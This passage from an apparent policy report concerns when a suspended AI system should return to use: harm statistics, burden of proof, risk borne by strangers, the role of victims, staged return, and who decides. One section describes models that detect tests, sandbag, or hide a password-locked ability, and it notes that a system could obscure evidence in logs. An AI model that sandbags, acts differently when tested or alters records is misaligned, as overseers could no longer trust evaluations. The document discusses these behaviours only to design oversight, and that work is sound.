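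The developer must also report every run, because the formula does not apply if it reports only a clean run and leaves out the failed ones. One failure in n calls raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n, the limit with no failures, to about 4.7/n. If the developer repairs the fault, it has changed the system and should restart the count from zero.

### Models that behave differently under test

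The rule of three works only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. It may behave differently for mundane reasons, such as actors in the tests speaking more clearly than a feverish caller would. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Perez reviews experiments in which models often suspected this, and describes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a password. Perez cautions that such experiments show what is possible but don't measure how common it is.

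More tests cannot rule out the possibility that an AI agent behaves well only when tested. Suppose a board thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is like this, and that such an agent would attempt a break-in on one real task in ten. The risk of an attempted break-in is then at least 1 in 200 per real task, even after a million clean tests.

For the night line, the board could test the system on real calls. The system would produce its advice as usual, but callers would hear only a nurse's advice. Because the system would receive the same information as in normal use, nothing in that information would indicate a test. This is harder with an agent, because its next step depends on what its last one did. Developers can replay past misbehaviour, as OpenAI did, and compare how the agent acts when its instructions mention a test and when they do not.

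Controls outside the model give better protection. Perez notes that a model only produces output, which ordinary software turns into action. Someone can revoke that software's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model produces. If the case for return relies on such controls, testers should try to break them, as OpenAI's testers did before its October restart.

The board also needs records that the system under review could not have changed. Anthropic recognises in its safety policy that future AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to obscure evidence, and it calls for very high standards of evidence in response. Perez thinks a higher standard is a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence. That is right, because 99% confidence calculated from altered logs is no more reliable than 95%.

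### Who must prove it, and how surely

The developer should have to prove that the harm is unlikely to recur, mainly because it has most of the evidence. Hospitals and banks often notice failures first, but Perez points out that they cannot inspect the model as an airline's engineers can inspect an aircraft. If a regulator had to prove that the fault remained, a developer could win by disclosing as little as possible. A developer also has no claim comparable to a parent's claim to family life. A wrongful refusal costs it money, a real loss but much less serious than losing a child.

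The best argument for putting the burden on the regulator is that withdrawal also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Callers lose the night line if the developer fails to prove its case, and a developer may decide that a small market is not worth the cost of the proof. A regulator that never has to justify a refusal can be too cautious with little consequence for itself. Switching a system off also does not always restore the service that came before it. Frimpong warns that staff can lose skills while a machine does their work, so nurses who have not assessed patients by telephone for years may be slower and less accurate than they were.

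Those losses should be weighed in the interests judgement, so the developer should still bear the burden of proof on recurrence, but users should have some protection. The regulator should decide by a deadline and publish its reasons. If the developer stops seeking the system's return, the hospital group or a patients' organisation should be able to apply instead, and the regulator should be able to demand the developer's records.

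The authority should bear the burden of proof in the first days after a stop. Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. That is fair when an authority has acted within hours on thin evidence. To keep the system off for longer, it should have to show that the system probably contributed to serious harm, or that there is a real possibility it will do so. After that, the suspension should last until the developer meets the conditions for return. If the authority had to renew its case every few weeks, it would have to keep proving a danger that the developer is best placed to examine.

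For the forecast, the board should set a maximum rate of serious harm and a level of confidence before it sees any results. It might require 95% confidence that the night line will seriously harm fewer than one caller in a million. Saparning similarly proposes that, for safety-critical uses, the lower end of the confidence interval for each of a system's scores must clear a threshold. Uncertainty then counts against the applicant, as it should if the applicant bears the burden of proof.

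But Saparning's scores are hard to interpret. Each of its five scales runs from 0 to 100, and the "externality" scale covers effects as different as discrimination and lost jobs. A low score on that scale could block a system that was unlikely to injure anyone, which would mix the finding about recurrence with the judgement about interests. Callers could not work out from a risk score of 70 how many of them might be hurt. Srivastava rejects overall scores for AI systems. A board should give its finding as a number of injuries per million uses, with the range of uncertainty.

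### When risk and benefit fall on different people

At the second stage, the board asks who would gain and who would lose. Suppose the repaired line would seriously harm one caller in a million, while long waits for a nurse seriously harm four in a million. If every caller faced these risks equally, each would be safer with the line on, and the board would need a very good reason to refuse.

This can be true on average but false for some callers. If callers with complicated histories make up 10% of calls and suffer all the harm the system causes, their risk is ten in a million with the line on, compared with four in a million when they wait for a nurse. The line would then put them at greater risk while making everyone else safer. The board could avoid this by letting the line return only for callers with simple complaints, as the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who could walk.

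A different kind of error would put strangers at risk. Suppose the system never misses an emergency but sometimes sends ambulances to callers who do not need them. For every million calls, it spares four callers a serious injury, but one other person is seriously injured because their ambulance is delayed. The totals are the same as before, but the injured person may never have used the line. She could not have opted out, and she may never learn why the ambulance was late.

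Forbidding every trade of this kind would be too strict, because an ambulance that goes to one patient is always unavailable to another. But the board should require more than a net benefit. The developer and the hospital group should first take every reasonable step to reduce the risk to strangers, for example by having a nurse confirm each ambulance dispatch. The remaining risk should stay below a limit set for strangers alone. The hospital group should look for injured strangers, since they will not know to complain, and compensate them without requiring proof of fault.

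Srivastava's method would help the board keep these groups apart. It records who would suffer each kind of harm, how badly and for how long, and whether anyone could reverse it. It does not convert injuries into money to add them to financial losses, or let business benefits outweigh a harm that the rules prohibit outright.

There are options besides returning the system to use or refusing to. When no repair is good enough, *Deployment Corrections* recommends alternatives such as retiring the model. It also recommends that developers warn customers with safety-critical uses first and help them switch to a backup. For the night line, the backup could be hiring more nurses, which might leave callers better off than either a risky return or a fifty-minute queue.

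### What say the injured should have

AI law gives injured people little influence. Under the EU AI Act a person can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but Perez notes that the authority has only to take the complaint into account. A board could give them a larger role in several ways:

| Role | Main advantage | Main danger | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Nobody can sacrifice them for other people's benefit | One person decides for everyone | A person's own use of the system |
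| Hearing | They may know things the developer has missed or left out | Sympathy may influence the recurrence finding | People already injured |
| Representative | Somebody speaks for people whom nobody can yet name | The representative may lack expertise or answer to nobody | People at risk |
| No role | The decision is quick | The developer's account goes unchallenged | Short suspensions after minor harm |

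The developer could also buy a victim's agreement if she held a veto over the whole system. If the woman who lost her feet could block the night line's return, the developer would have a strong reason to offer her a large settlement for her consent. She might deserve the money, but her consent would be no evidence that other callers were safe. Where several people have been injured, they may also disagree. Collective consent of the kind Niigata gave is more defensible, but it suits a danger concentrated in one place, and the people in Grok's images could have lived anywhere.

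A hearing should have two stages. The woman can give evidence about the call at the first, but her views on whether the line should return belong at the second. The board should answer her in writing, and she should have the right to be heard whether or not she is also suing.

The representative of people at risk needs access to the test results, money for an independent expert and a right to appeal. For the night line, a patients' organisation that the developer does not fund could appoint the representative. Kim and colleagues include affected communities among the people an assessor should interview. Such interviews would improve the evidence but would not give anyone a right to challenge the decision.

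The board should also keep redress for victims separate from the decision to return a system to use, because neither switching a system off nor managing its return well will pay the debts of the people it harmed. Frimpong describes an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

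### GPT-4o: users who wanted it back

People affected by the same system can want opposite things. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind much of ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some compared the change to losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

On 26 August Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the 16-year-old's suicide. Perez cites their complaint and a November Associated Press report on seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions. The harm is only alleged, and GPT-4o's return did not follow a safety suspension, because OpenAI had replaced it to introduce a newer model. But the company did have to decide whether to restore a model that some people loved, shortly before others blamed it for a death.

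The users' protests, like the natalizumab patients' testimony, were better evidence of what they valued than of what would be good for them. Unlike a drug, a chatbot can talk with its users for months, and if its warmth makes some of them dependent on it, the people most at risk may be among those who ask for it most strongly. A board should not dismiss their wishes, since many lonely adults may understand the risk and still be better off with the model. It should look for evidence of how heavy users fare over time, including those who stop using it.

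The lawsuits have the opposite limitation, because they reveal severe cases but not how often they happen or how many people the model helped. At the first stage, a board would need tests of long conversations with people in distress and a comparison with the model that would replace GPT-4o. At the second stage, it should hear from both groups and from someone representing users in crisis who cannot speak for themselves.

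A conditional return could address some of both groups' concerns, for example by limiting the model to adults and interrupting conversations that become dangerous. A California bill that did not become law would have required such interruptions. According to Perez, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying once a user had shown credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, which would have had a commercial reason to resume the conversation. The pause could also hurt someone with nobody else to talk to, so it would need to come with immediate human help.

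### Returning in stages and stopping again

A summary of *Deployment Corrections* describes restricting a model without shutting it down by limiting who can use it, how often, for what purposes and with which abilities. A board can lift the same restrictions one at a time. The night line could first run silently beside the nurses, then answer short calls, then take long calls with a nurse checking each answer before the caller hears it. The nurse would stop checking only if the evidence justified it. Perez suggests that agents acting on other systems delay irreversible steps, for instance by keeping deleted files recoverable, so that a person has time to intervene.

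Returning the system in stages limits the damage from a failed repair, but it is a slow way to prove that a repair works. At 200 calls a night, the dangerous kind of call would arrive about once in five nights, so the line would take about 80 years to receive 6,000 of them. The board should therefore require the test calls before the system returns to use, and combine results from every hospital that uses it.

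It should also decide in advance what would lead to another withdrawal. Saparning would revoke or suspend a licence after a serious incident, or if the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond what the licence covers, or regulators changed the thresholds. The night line needs a more precise rule for incidents. It receives about 73,000 calls a year. If the repair has reduced the rate of serious harm from the old cause to 1 in 2,000,000, the chance of another such injury in the first year is under 4%. If the repair did nothing, the chance is about 31%. One more injury would be reason enough to switch the line off while investigators find the cause, because such an injury is about eight times as likely if the repair failed.

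A quiet first year is much less informative, because even an unrepaired line would have a 69% chance of a quiet year. The hospital group should also count the wrong answers that nurses catch, because these will be more frequent than injuries and appear sooner. With AI agents, problems can build up through small steps that each look harmless. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. A board could suspend an agent after a pattern of such warnings, without waiting for an injury.

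Somebody must have the power and the duty to act on these triggers. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a typical frontier developer. They found a named role with authority to widen a model's use, but none with authority to narrow or pause it. They point out that such people may exist inside the companies. The terms of return for the night line should name a person on duty every night who can switch it off without asking the developer.

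### Who should decide

If the harm was minor and easy to reverse, the developer and the deployer can decide themselves whether to return the system to use, provided they record their reasons. After serious harm, both have too much at stake to make that decision, so a technical panel should determine whether the harm is likely to recur, and a public authority should weigh the competing interests.

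The authority should choose the panel, although the developer can pay for its work. Kim and colleagues favour outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest, but they count anyone who is not on the team that built or runs the system as an outsider. That would include a consultant whom the developer selects and who hopes for more work from it. Saparning would rely on insurers to refuse cover to systems without a licence. Insurers have a reason to avoid harm that they would have to pay for, but less reason to care about injuries that nobody can trace to the system. His paper also presents control over licences as a source of competitive advantage and profit, which is a good reason to keep that control away from companies that earn more by approving more systems.

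Evaluators need access as much as they need independence. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting independent evaluators, under a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would give them the same access as employees and a right to publish. These evaluators could quickly tell a panel whether a developer's account of a repair was complete. But Perez points out that the arrangement would rest on contracts, not law, and a developer could end a contract after an unwelcome report. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five organisations to verify AI models, though developers will not have to take part.

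The authority should first set a maximum rate of harm, and the panel should then report whether the evidence shows that the system stays within it. The authority could still refuse a system that passed, for example because strangers would bear all the risk. It should be able to return a system that failed only if it publicly raises the limit and explains why. Under a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, a company ordered to stop an AI system could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days. Injured people and users should have a similar right to challenge a decision on return, with enough time to read the evidence. If the panel's members cannot agree on the likely rate of harm, they should publish their separate estimates. The authority should then use the highest estimate with reasonable support, because the developer has the burden of proof.
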